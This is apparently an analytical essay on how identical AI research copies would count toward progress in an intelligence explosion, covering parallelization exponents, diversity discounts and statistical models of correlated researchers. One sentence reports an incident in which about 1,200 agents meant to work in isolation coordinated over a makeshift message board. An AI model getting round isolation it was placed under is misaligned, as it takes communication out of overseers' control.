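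Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as a company grows. Staff increases by a factor of 5 from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and by a factor of 50 from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They describe the penalty as roughly equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, so each increase contributes a factor of about 3. Speed contributes a factor of 50 each time, so number and speed together give about 160 before accounting for skill (own calculation). The guess of 20 is much lower, as one would expect when the total computing power for experiments stays the same.

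The symmetry is open to doubt. One commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, while today's methods of AI development evolved under a very different ratio of labor to computing power. A company that had always lived with SlowCorp's constraints would have found ways around some of them, such as by automating more of its experiments. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change and is weak evidence of what AutomatedCorp would gain. AutomatedCorp also has an advantage in time. Its 50 years would let it run a five-year training run on 50,000 chips, but the real company would have to fit that run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this advantage, which one commenter found hard to do.

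Another commenter objected that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The respondent granted that parallelization penalties could be large. At an exponent of 0.4, which the respondent considered about the most severe penalty anyone had proposed, 50 times as many workers are roughly equivalent to a 5-fold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times faster, and the penalty doesn't apply to that speed increase.

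On those figures, AutomatedCorp has about 240 times NormalCorp's labor, before counting skill. If the 196,000 extra copies contributed nothing, it would still have 50 times as much from speed alone. Applying the exponent to number times speed would instead give $2{,}500^{0.4} \approx 23$, less than half of what speed alone provides (own calculation).

A lack of diversity among the copies could still take the total below 50. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that a group of AI researchers might do worse than a group of people, even if each AI matches any individual person, because less varied minds miss the best ideas. But they assume that someone has solved this problem. Without that assumption, the 200,000 copies might be so alike that they count as only 400 people, a tenth of the staff they replaced. AutomatedCorp would then have $0.1^{0.4} \times 50 \approx 20$ times NormalCorp's labor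 (own calculation).

The 50 includes a factor of 3 because AI systems don't stop for nights and weekends, and an allowance for better coordination and for sharing work with weaker models. Working around the clock is serial speed in the sense used here, but coordination among models is partly a matter of parallel work. A forecaster who includes coordination in speed and also raises λ because copies coordinate well would be counting it twice.

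### Can enough copies replace a better researcher?

Skill is harder to place in the equation than speed because it has no natural unit, so Davidson converts it into copies. He asks how many extra researchers of the old quality would add as much to progress as a slight improvement in researcher quality does today. In his illustration, either raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect. A workforce skilled enough to make progress ten times as fast would then count as about 500 times as many researchers (own calculation).

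Tadepalli's example of the first-year students and Alec Radford is an objection to this kind of conversion. Davidson more or less agrees, since he accepts that no number of average researchers may be able to match a super-genius. He uses the 500 to express greater skill as an equivalent number of researchers, and his purposes require only that the skill makes progress ten times as fast. The conversion goes wrong when it is run from number to skill, so that a company has 500 times as many mediocre copies and the model treats them as brilliant.

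Tadepalli's alternative separates the number of AI researchers from their skill. Efficiency determines how many researchers' worth of work the same chips can supply, and capability determines the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. With Tadepalli's baseline for how easily tasks substitute for each other, an unlimited supply of AI labor that could do half the tasks would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could produce alone. If it could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times (own calculation). Number and skill can still substitute for each other within each task, so the model prevents a large enough group of students from matching Radford only if there are tasks the students can't do.

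A forecaster should apply the diversity discount to the actual number of copies before accounting for their skill. Suppose the copy exponent, γ, is 0.8. If the forecaster instead converts skill into extra copies and then applies γ to the total, a gain in skill that should have made progress 10 times as fast makes it only 6.3 times as fast (own calculation). A lack of variety among the researchers doesn't justify that reduction.

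In Tadepalli's model, a diversity discount would apply to efficiency if the company uses efficiency gains to run more copies. An explosion in this model requires the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability to both exceed 1, and the estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. A γ below about 0.93 would bring the returns to efficiency under 1 without changing the returns to capability (own calculation). Both estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so this calculation is more a guide to where the discount would matter than a forecast.

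### Spending a fixed compute budget

A company with a given stock of chips can choose to run more copies of an AI researcher, run them faster, let each one think for longer, or run a larger model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that companies use additional computing power to run more copies, although MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They think research effort could grow much faster if companies also made their AI researchers smarter.

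In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, a researcher at 50 times human speed needs about 10 H100s, and one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. Running a researcher 50 times faster therefore takes about 50 times the computing power, ignoring the efficiency gained by running a model slowly. The table assumes the same proportional relationship for the 30 × 30 company, with a γ of 0.8 for illustration (own calculation).

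| Copies per employee | Speed of each | Progress with λ = 0.4 on copies | With γ = 0.8 as well | Loss from the diversity discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 42% |
| 90 | 10 | 60 | 42 | 30% |
| 30 | 30 | 117 | 89 | 24% |
| 9 | 100 | 241 | 202 | 16% |

All four companies do the same amount of work per day, but the last makes the most progress and would lose the least if its copies turned out to think alike. At a λ of 0.4, faster copies are a better use of money than more copies as long as doubling the speed multiplies the cost per copy by less than $2^{1/0.4} \approx 5.7$. With a γ of 0.8, the limit rises to 8.7 (own calculation). These figures all assume that experiments keep up with the researchers, which is less plausible further down the table.

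*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes an extreme case for speed over number of copies. It separates routine engineering, such as tuning and scaling experiments, from new architectures and theoretical insights. Many copies can share the routine work, but the paper treats insight as fundamentally serial, so extra copies don't help with it at all. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year of insight into a few days. If this is right, a diversity discount matters only for routine work, where using identical copies probably does the least harm. But the claim comes from the paper's own model of work, and it leaves out the chance that one of a thousand independent attempts finds an idea the others missed.

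*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long run with several independent runs that use the same total computing power. Splitting the budget helped substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but newer models generally gained less. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were all less likely to solve a problem in at least one of ten shorter runs than in one long run. The runs couldn't share what they learned the way a team of researchers would, so the comparison probably understates what parallel copies can do.

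Longer thinking can also make up for a weaker model. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, tested Claude Opus 5 at several levels of effort. The most demanding setup required the model to generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments before it could sit idle, unless the current experiment finished first. The model's score rose with the number of tokens, and this was the only setup in which it was statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5. The comparison covers six tasks, too few to rule out a real difference. A company that used longer thinking to improve taste would have fewer copies to run, so a diversity discount would affect it less.

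For larger models, the choice depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Davidson's median assumptions imply that ten times the effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms, makes researchers good enough to speed up progress 4 times. When he recalculated the figure from a survey of AI company researchers and an estimate by Greenblatt, he got 2.2. Ten times as many copies, at a λ of 0.4, would speed up progress 2.5 times, which falls between the two. With a γ of 0.8, the copies would speed it up only 2.1 times, less than the better model would on either of Davidson's figures, before counting the extra compute needed to run the better model (own calculation).

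## Whether an exponent taken from human research covers identical copies

Exponents such as 0.4 and 0.75 are judgments about human research. Several losses stop a thousand people from making progress a thousand times as fast as one person, and λ combines them into a single number. With copies of one model, some of these losses would shrink and others would grow, so a λ taken from human research could be either too low or too high.

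### What a human λ contains

Suppose each loss is itself a power of the number of researchers, $n$, so that duplicated projects multiply the rate of progress by $n^{-d}$, coordination costs multiply it by $n^{-c}$, and so on. The exponents then simply add up (own simplification):

$$\lambda = 1 - d - c - s - q - o$$

where:

- $d$ is the loss from duplicated projects
- $c$ is the loss from coordination
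- $s$ is the loss from steps that have to follow one another
- $q$ is the loss from the falling quality of later hires
- $o$ is the loss from overlap in how researchers think.

Nobody seems to have measured the five separately, but for most of them there is reason to expect copies to differ from people in a particular direction.

Repeating a research project gains almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing, where a second set of inputs can at least make a second set of goods. A second description of the same algorithm is close to worthless. People duplicate projects partly because rival firms keep secrets from each other. Copies inside one company could all read the same record of past experiments, and they presumably wouldn't leave to start competitors, so $d$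 should be smaller for them. It wouldn't fall to zero across the industry, since each company would still run its own copies in secret.

Identical copies should also be easier to coordinate. New copies don't need years of education, because they can begin with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and identical context, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, which is a little evidence that current models can organize themselves. But a workforce of millions would have to divide up research directions and combine its results on a scale that no research organization has tried, so a low $c$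 for a thousand copies may not hold for a million.

People and copies face mostly the same sequential steps. Some computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. Extra copies can start more runs at once, but neither extra copies nor extra people can shorten a run. Copies that think faster would shorten the planning between runs, but that is a gain in serial speed, which the exponent shouldn't include.

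Copies avoid falling quality completely, since the millionth copy is as able as the first. Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes in human research to falling quality. Whether removing it should raise λ depends on how a model measures research effort. If effort is the number of researchers, a weak researcher counts as much as a strong one, and λ has to be lower to account for the difference. But Bloom and colleagues measure effort by R&D spending, as Chan and colleagues point out. If weaker researchers earn less, this measure already gives them less weight, and raising λ because copies are equally able would correct for the same thing twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their β from Bloom and colleagues, so they may be correcting twice when they suggest a λ closer to 1 for AI researchers.

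Overlap in thinking is the only loss that is clearly greater for copies of one model than for human researchers. A λ estimated from human research already reflects some overlap, because people in the same field share textbooks, supervisors and fashions, but copies share everything they learned in training.

Most of these differences favor the copies, but their size matters more than their number. If λ is 0.75 for humans and half of the 0.25 shortfall from 1 comes from the falling quality of later hires, equally able copies would have a λ of 0.875, other things being equal. Greater overlap would bring this back down to 0.75 if it made a million copies worth only about 140,000 equally able people with ordinary human variety (a copy exponent of $0.75/0.875 \approx 0.86$). A λ of 0.75 is then too high if the copies are worth less than that, and too low if they are worth more. If cheaper coordination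 and less duplication also raised λ to 0.95, the break-even point would drop to about 55,000 people (own calculation).

### What historical data can identify

Historical data can't separate these five losses and are barely enough to estimate their total, which is why so many published values of λ are assumptions. Bloom and colleagues, for instance, set λ to 1 in their main estimates.

As the earlier algebra showed, steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. Tadepalli adds that the level of technology, $A$, has no natural units, so only ratios such as λ/β are meaningful and can be estimated from data.

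To estimate λ separately from β, a researcher needs research effort to change abruptly. If effort doubles overnight and stays there, the growth rate doubles at once when λ is 1 and β is 0.8, but rises by only 32% when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32. In both cases, growth falls back to its old rate once the technology is $2^{1.25} \approx 2.4$ times as advanced as it was before the change (own calculation). The immediate jump depends only on λ, while the lasting gain in technology depends on the ratio λ/β, which is 1.25 in both cases. Few fields have had such jumps in effort, and other things usually changed at the same time in those that have.

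Erdil and colleagues survey four estimation methods suited to different amounts of data: naive calculations, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference. The naive calculation is the ratio of growth rates described earlier, so it can only recover $r$. The other methods can fit a whole path of progress and might separate λ from β, but they require more assumptions.

Estimates of $r$ can vary considerably with the method. For software that solves linear programming problems, a standard type of optimization problem, the naive value is 1.51, while a fuller model that lets progress vary randomly gives a median of 1.08. The gap came up in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, after a commenter checked the paper's figures against the survey. The co-author preferred the naive values, considering them less exposed to errors from the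 choice of model. Shah and colleagues call the survey the most detailed study so far of returns to software R&D, and report that its evidence for an $r$ above 1 is inconclusive.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate values for λ and β in three subfields of AI research. It measures research labor by the number of distinct authors who have published in the subfield. The table puts its results next to other estimates of $r$, as Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues report them.

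| Source | Area | Central $r$ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | A third AI subfield | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
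| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli constructed the chess interval from a standard error of 0.15.

The real uncertainty is probably wider than the intervals, because they take the data as given. Chan and colleagues list several problems with the data:

- Estimates for AI usually measure how much less computing power it takes to train a model of given quality. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply a trained model runs, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar.
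- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and improvements in the programs that let a model use tools. Counting them would raise $r$.
- Some software advances need a lot of computing power to pay off. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Part of the measured software progress may therefore come from growing hardware, which would make $r$ too high for a forecast with hardware held fixed.
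- Authors are hard to count because somebody has to draw the boundary of the field. If the technology grows 36% a year and authors in a narrow field grow 20%, $r$ is 1.8. If the neighboring fields also contributed and authors across all of them grew 30%, $r$ is 1.2 (own calculation).

Tadepalli counts AI company staff instead of authors. That number has grown about 2.3- or 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT. This growth is closer to an abrupt change in effort than most fields have had, but the companies' computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so it's hard to separate the effect of more staff from the effect of more computing power.

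Newer figures from the companies don't fill the gap either. OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays of runtime per human workday by mid-August 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of how research acceleration might unfold, classes this as an operational indicator. It doesn't measure effective research labor or λ/β. The figure would be the same even if the agents had spent those days duplicating each other's work.

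Since $r$ already contains λ, a forecaster can judge whether progress accelerates without a separate estimate of λ, provided that copies have the same λ as the people who produced the historical record. Tadepalli uses $r$ this way and finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. If $n$ copies count as $n^{\gamma}$ researchers, however, the relevant ratio is $\gamma r$ (own calculation), and better measurements of human progress would not reveal γ.

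### Why one estimate of λ is above 1

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged across the three subfields, are a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many researchers would make it about 16,000 times as fast (own calculation). But Whitfill's compute-bottleneck paper with Wu requires λ to be at most 1, as does Tadepalli.

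This could reflect a real effect. Researchers build on each other's tools and results, and a field may need a certain number of people before specialists can appear. But these benefits probably don't outweigh all five of the losses above, and there are more ordinary explanations.

One possible explanation for the 1.40 is that something else grew along with the number of authors. Suppose the true λ is 0.5, and 1% more computing power for experiments raises the rate of progress by 0.3%. If computing power grew three times as fast as the number of authors, an estimate that leaves it out would include both effects in λ and give $0.5 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.4$. With a β of 1.01, $r$ would then appear to be 1.39, but with hardware held fixed it would be only 0.5 (own calculation). The numbers are made up to reproduce the 1.40, so they don't show that compute is the cause, only that a forecaster could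 get a λ of 1.40 from a field in which parallel researchers duplicate a great deal of each other's work.

Undercounting labor would have a similar effect. Real research effort might grow faster than the number of authors, because neighboring fields contribute more and more or because each author has better tools. Progress would then be attributed to too few people, making the estimated λ too high relative to β.

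If λ measured redundancy, $1 - \lambda$ would be the exponent for the work lost when people work in parallel. For this estimate it is −0.40, which can't be a loss. A fitted λ reflects everything that changed as the field added people, including help, duplication, and any inputs the data left out. The rule that λ can't exceed 1 comes from assuming in advance that λ represents duplication. That assumption is reasonable in a model, but it means a modeler can't infer the amount of duplication from a fitted λ.

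If λ is cut from 1.40 to 1 and β stays at 1.01, $r$ falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears, although the evidence hasn't changed. If β falls in proportion to λ, $r$ stays at 1.39 and only the timing changes. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with a λ of 1.40 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. The same method gives about 23 months at a λ of 1 and 44 months at 0.5 (own calculation).

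### A company staffed by Avas

The most direct argument about whether copies count as much as people took place in the same online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*. The paper's parameter gamma determines how the number of AI researchers grows with effective compute, the combination of computing power and software efficiency. At gamma's default value of 1, doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers.

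A commenter objected to this default, and to assuming that the resulting AI researchers have the same attributes as human ones. Doubling a chatbot's thinking time or training time doesn't make its results twice as good. And two AI systems running in parallel aren't like two new employees, who each bring different ideas, training and background.

Davidson's co-author replied that a company copies an AI researcher to work on several tasks at once, so the accuracy of one answer on one task is the wrong comparison. In a thought experiment, the co-author then asked whether $n$ copies of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher, would contribute more or less research, weighted by quality, than $n$ newly hired engineers. The copies would all start with Ava's background, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas. New hires come from a fixed pool of talent, so later hires would be further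 below Ava's level. The co-author granted that a gamma of 1 isn't a conceptual truth but was confident that it is approximately right.

The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but said a large software company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots and biases in every part of it. They thought scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement, and doubted that five chatbot instances would produce research ideas five times as good as one instance would.

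The paper's gamma and the copy exponent γ are the same only if a company spends all its extra effective compute on running more copies. If it runs larger models or lets each copy think for longer, gamma also has to cover the returns to better thinking. The commenter's point about chatbots is about those returns. The Ava argument is about copying alone, so it applies directly to γ.

A human λ may include the falling quality of new hires, so a forecaster who uses one should find it useful to compare copies with new hires. The reply is then a reason to put γ above 1. In the earlier example, where equal ability raises λ from 0.75 to 0.875, γ would be about 1.17 before allowing for shared blind spots (own calculation). The groupthink objection is a reason to put γ lower. Setting γ at about 1 is therefore a guess that the two effects roughly cancel, and nobody in the exchange offered data on the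 size of either.

Retraining is the weaker part of the reply. If each Ava spends a year learning a different specialty, the company gains variety but loses a year of work from each of them, and they may all still judge which results look promising in the same way. The talent argument is stronger, but it applies less to an elite team. A company can hire 50 more people from a pool of thousands of strong candidates while barely lowering its standards, but it would have to lower them to hire a million.

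The two sides also seem to have workforces of different sizes in mind. Gains could be proportional with a few Avas and still fall steeply with a hundred thousand. A single exponent can't represent both, because a γ of 1 for small numbers means a γ of 1 for all numbers. This is one reason the formula for similar copies needs separate treatment.

### Making the copies differ

Trammell agrees with the commenter about current models. He thinks a group of AI copies today has much less cognitive diversity than a human team of the same size, and that this is a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

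Einstein is a good example because he resisted the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Bohr defended. Many research problems depend less on a single disputed judgment. If a hundred Einsteins had a hundred separate calculations to do, their shared opinions would do little harm, mainly by influencing which calculations they thought worth doing.

However, Trammell doesn't expect the limitation to last. Neural networks are much more malleable than brains, and he thinks investment in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and continual learning should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. If so, γ could rise over time, and could depend on how much a company spends on such training. A γ measured on today's models could be too low for the models that eventually automate research.

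The incentive to diversify copies grows with their number. Suppose copies could raise γ from 0.8 to 0.9 by giving up a fifth of their working time to specialized learning, with λ at 0.75. A thousand copies would then make progress about 34% faster despite the lost time, while five copies would make progress about 10% slower. The break-even point is around 20 copies (own calculation). A company with millions of copies would therefore have good reason to diversify them, but it may not be able to. An instruction to "think differently", for example, may not change the judgments that training has built in.

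Identical copies coordinate easily largely because they start with the same weights and the same context. As they acquire different training and memories, they may need to explain more to each other, as people do. Forecasters who assume an AI workforce has both the easy coordination of identical copies and the variety of a mixed team need to explain how a company would get both.

### Checking for double counting and omission

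A diversity discount should cover only the difference between the copies and the human researchers whose work was used to estimate λ. One way to check for double counting is to replace the copies in the model with equally fast and able people who are as varied as those researchers. The discount should then disappear, with γ equal to 1. If it still reduces the workforce, it is counting overlap that λ already covers.

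For example, suppose a human λ of 0.75 already includes a loss of 0.10 from overlap in thinking, and the same loss for copies is 0.25. The forecaster should subtract only the extra 0.15, which gives a λ of 0.60, or a γ of 0.8. Subtracting the whole 0.25 would give a λ of 0.50, and the forecast for a million copies would be progress 1,000 times as fast as with one researcher, instead of the correct figure of about 4,000 (own calculation). Similarly, an exponent measured in experiments on teams of AI agents would already include the effect of those agents' sameness and would need no further discount.

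A million copies that received the same instructions and ran without any randomness would all generate exactly the same text, so together they would be worth one researcher. A model that applies a λ of 0.75 to their number would put their progress at about 32,000 times that of one researcher (own calculation). Real copies vary more than this, but a λ from human research doesn't cover the extreme case, because no human team has ever had so little variety.

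A milder version of the check, closer to a choice a company might face, replaces half of the copies with copies of an unrelated model that is just as fast and capable and coordinates just as easily. If blind spots matter, the mixed workforce should make faster progress, since one model will sometimes notice what the other overlooks. None of the nine takeoff models compared earlier would change its forecast in response to this replacement.

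## Writing the similarity of copies into a formula

The copy exponent γ, which is used to count $n$ copies as $n^{\gamma}$ researchers, is convenient because it fits into the equation next to λ. Whether a power law fits depends on what the copies are doing. A company that asks a million copies the same question and averages their answers may gain little after the first ten. If it asks each copy for a new algorithm and keeps the best one, the later copies still help.

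Statistics and economics have standard results for both situations, and for a third in which researchers collect distinct ideas. None of the nine takeoff models compared earlier uses these results, so this section applies them to AI researchers only as an illustration. The running example has a million copies whose results correlate at 0.3, a round number rather than a measured one.

Suppose copy $i$ gets a result with score $X_i$ on some problem, where

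$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

$Z$ is the part that all copies share on that problem, such as a blind spot from training. $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to copy $i$, which comes from randomness or from its instructions. Both are random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between any two copies is then ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent researchers and 1 for copies that always get the same result.

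### Averaging judgments

Say the copies each estimate how much a change to the training method would help, and the company takes the average. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one, so the variance of the average is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n} = \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates has a variance of $1/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that $n$ copies are worth:

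$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians use this formula, the Kish design effect, when the people in a sample resemble each other. However large $n$ gets, $m$ never exceeds $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent judgments, while a thousand copies and a million copies are each worth 3.3 (own calculation).

Correlation causes a similar problem in voting. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But as *When Agents Disagree* (2026) recounts, Ladha showed in 1992 that positive correlation between voters weakens the theorem.

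*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the Kish formula to teams of up to 30 language-model agents, with a correlation that changes with team size $n$ as $\rho_n = cn^{-b}$. (The paper writes β for $b$, but this is unrelated to idea difficulty.) If $b$ is 0, the team is never worth more than $1/c$ agents. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, a large team is worth about $n^b/c$ agents, which is a power law with a copy exponent of $b$.

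On multiple-choice questions, $b$ was about 0. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with free-form answers, separate attempts by one small model gave a $c$ of 0.43 and a $b$ of 0.25. A million copies would then be worth about 70 (own calculation), but this estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from 30 agents to a million.

"Independent" is also somewhat ambiguous. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe separate runs of a model as independent by construction, yet their fit for such runs on one multiple-choice test has a $c$ of 0.93. These can both be true because two runs on the same problem use separate random numbers but draw from the same distribution, and its most likely answer may be wrong. This shared tendency is $Z$ in the equation for $X_i$, and the discount has to include it.

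Their main measure counts agreement between answers, but for forecasting, the ρ in the formula should be the correlation between errors, because copies also agree when they are all right. One reasoning model answered 87% of the questions correctly by itself, and five copies of it had an effective team size of 1.02. On GSM-Hard, 30 agents that revised their own answers counted as about six, while 30 that debated with each other counted as 1.8. But the accuracy of the two kinds of team differed by no more than five percentage points, and many of the extra distinct answers were different wrong answers.

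*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured performance more directly and found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. If the two diverse agents were independent and individually as able as the 16, the Kish formula would imply a ρ of at least 0.47 among the identical agents (own calculation). The two may not have been independent, in which case ρ would be higher. The paper also shows that no team can extract more information about an answer than the initial uncertainty about it, so even perfectly varied researchers would run into diminishing returns on a single question.

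### Searching for the best result

Often research needs only one good result, and the average doesn't matter. The shared part $Z$ raises or lowers every copy's score equally, so the best score is

$$\max_i X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_i \varepsilon_i$$

Over many problems $Z$ averages out to zero. If the individual parts follow a normal distribution, the largest of $n$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ on average when $n$ is large. The expected best score is therefore about $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{2\ln n}$, compared with $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ for $m$ independent researchers. Setting these equal gives $\ln m = (1-\rho)\ln n$, or

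$$m = n^{1-\rho}$$

For searching, the copy exponent is therefore approximately $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.3$, a million copies are equivalent to $10^{6 \times 0.7}$, or about 16,000, independent researchers. The approximation converges slowly, and the exact expected maxima give about 25,000 (own calculation). By either estimate, the copies are equivalent to thousands of times more independent researchers for searching than for averaging at the same correlation.

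This assumes that the company can recognize the best result. If copies of the same model judge the results, they may all undervalue the same unusual idea, and the search is then only as good as their shared judgment. Running experiments is a better way to judge results, but it requires computing power. *When Agents Disagree* points out that Hong and Page's well-known theorem on diverse groups outperforming groups of abler individuals also depends on an effective way of combining what the members produce.

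Going from a million independent researchers to 16,000 lowers the expected best score only from 4.9 standard deviations above the mean to 4.1. How much value is lost depends on how much more valuable the very best ideas are than the merely good ones. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for 48% to 93% of total profits in different samples, and that payoffs roughly follow a log-normal distribution. In his simulations, one more standard deviation multiplies the payoff by ten. At that rate, the best idea from the million copies would typically be worth about a sixth of the best idea from a million independent researchers (own calculation).

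The exponent of $1-\rho$ is also sensitive to how far an individual copy can stray from what the copies have in common. If no copy gets more than three standard deviations away, a million copies are equivalent to only about 100 independent researchers. If instead the individual parts have a heavy tail, so that the chance of a score above $x$ falls off as $x^{-3}$, the million are equivalent to about 590,000 (own calculation). The loss is then 41% however many copies there are, so the copy exponent is 1. Watching a few dozen copies can't show which tail is right, because the result depends on outliers as rare as one copy in a million.

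### How many designs to build

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when it had to decide how many rival designs to fund before committing to one. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

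Scherer works through an example from Nelson's later paper of 1961. Building a prototype of a fighter aircraft costs 10 million dollars and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing development takes another 50 million dollars and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another 100 million dollars and 50 months. With one prototype, the project takes 90 million dollars and 58 months on average. With two, the averages fall to 88 million dollars and 50.8 months, because the Air Force can usually avoid the bad outcome. If each month of delay costs a million dollars, the best number of prototypes is three.

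Nelson treats each design's success as independent of the others. If the designers think alike and the outcomes correlate at 0.3, the chance that both of two designs disappoint rises from 36% to 43%. A second prototype then raises the average cost to 91.6 million dollars but still saves enough time to be worth building. A third doesn't, so the best number of prototypes falls from three to two. If the designs always succeed or fail together, the best number is one (own calculation, using a beta-binomial model for three designs).

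*The simple economics of research portfolios*, a 1987 paper, criticized earlier work for the "unsatisfactory" assumption that risks are independent. It also argued that parallel research is not necessarily wasteful, because society benefits from spreading its bets over several uncertain projects. A company running copies of one model gets this benefit only if the bets really differ.

### Collecting distinct ideas

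Sometimes several ideas are worth having, but finding the same one twice adds nothing. Suppose $K$ ideas are within reach and each attempt lands on one of them at random. The chance that $n$ attempts all miss a particular idea is $(1-1/K)^n$, or about $e^{-n/K}$. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore about

$$K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right)$$

Scherer tested a case like this by simulating darts thrown at a board with 100 cells, where each cell is a project with its own payoff. On average, about 36 of 100 throws hit a cell that had already been hit, and the formula gives 37. The simulated throws are independent, but he warns that payoffs would be lower if one organization favored certain technical approaches, so that its throws clustered.

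Gabrovski (2023), in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, gets the same formula for firms that choose projects without knowing what their rivals have chosen. With as many firms as ideas, 37% of the ideas are left untouched and 37% of the firms duplicate someone else's work. With three firms per idea, only 5% of the ideas are left untouched, but 68% of the firms duplicate work (own calculation). A company running many copies could avoid this duplication by assigning each copy a different project, provided someone can list the projects.

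The pool of ideas can also grow from one period to the next. Gabrovski assumes, following Kortum (1997) and others, that knowledge is cumulative, so each finished idea leads to more than one new project. This growth keeps crowding from becoming permanent, but within a period, extra researchers still can't find more ideas than the pool contains.

The commenter who imagined a thousand AI research groups finding the same 20 insights 50 times over was describing this case with a $K$ of 20. Twenty groups choosing at random would find about 13 of the 20 insights. Finding all of them would take 72 groups on average, leaving more than 900 of the thousand with nothing to add (own calculation).

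However, researchers with nothing in common would also sometimes pick the same project. Similarity matters because it reduces the number of ideas the group can reach. If 1,000 varied people could reach 1,000 ideas and 1,000 copies could reach only 20, the people would find about 632 ideas and the copies would find 20 (own calculation).

Equally likely ideas are also unrealistic, since some occur to almost everyone and others to almost no one. A common way to model this is a Zipf distribution, in which the chance of hitting on the $k$-th most obvious idea is proportional to $1/k^s$. The number of times that $n$ attempts turn up this idea is then proportional to $n/k^s$. The attempts will almost certainly find the ideas for which this number is well above 1, which are those with a rank up to roughly $n^{1/s}$. Rarer ideas add a total that grows at the same rate. So if $s$ is above 1, the number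 of distinct ideas grows about as

$$n^{1/s}$$

and the copy exponent, relative to researchers who never duplicate each other, is $1/s$. Most of the copies rediscover the obvious ideas, but new ones keep turning up.

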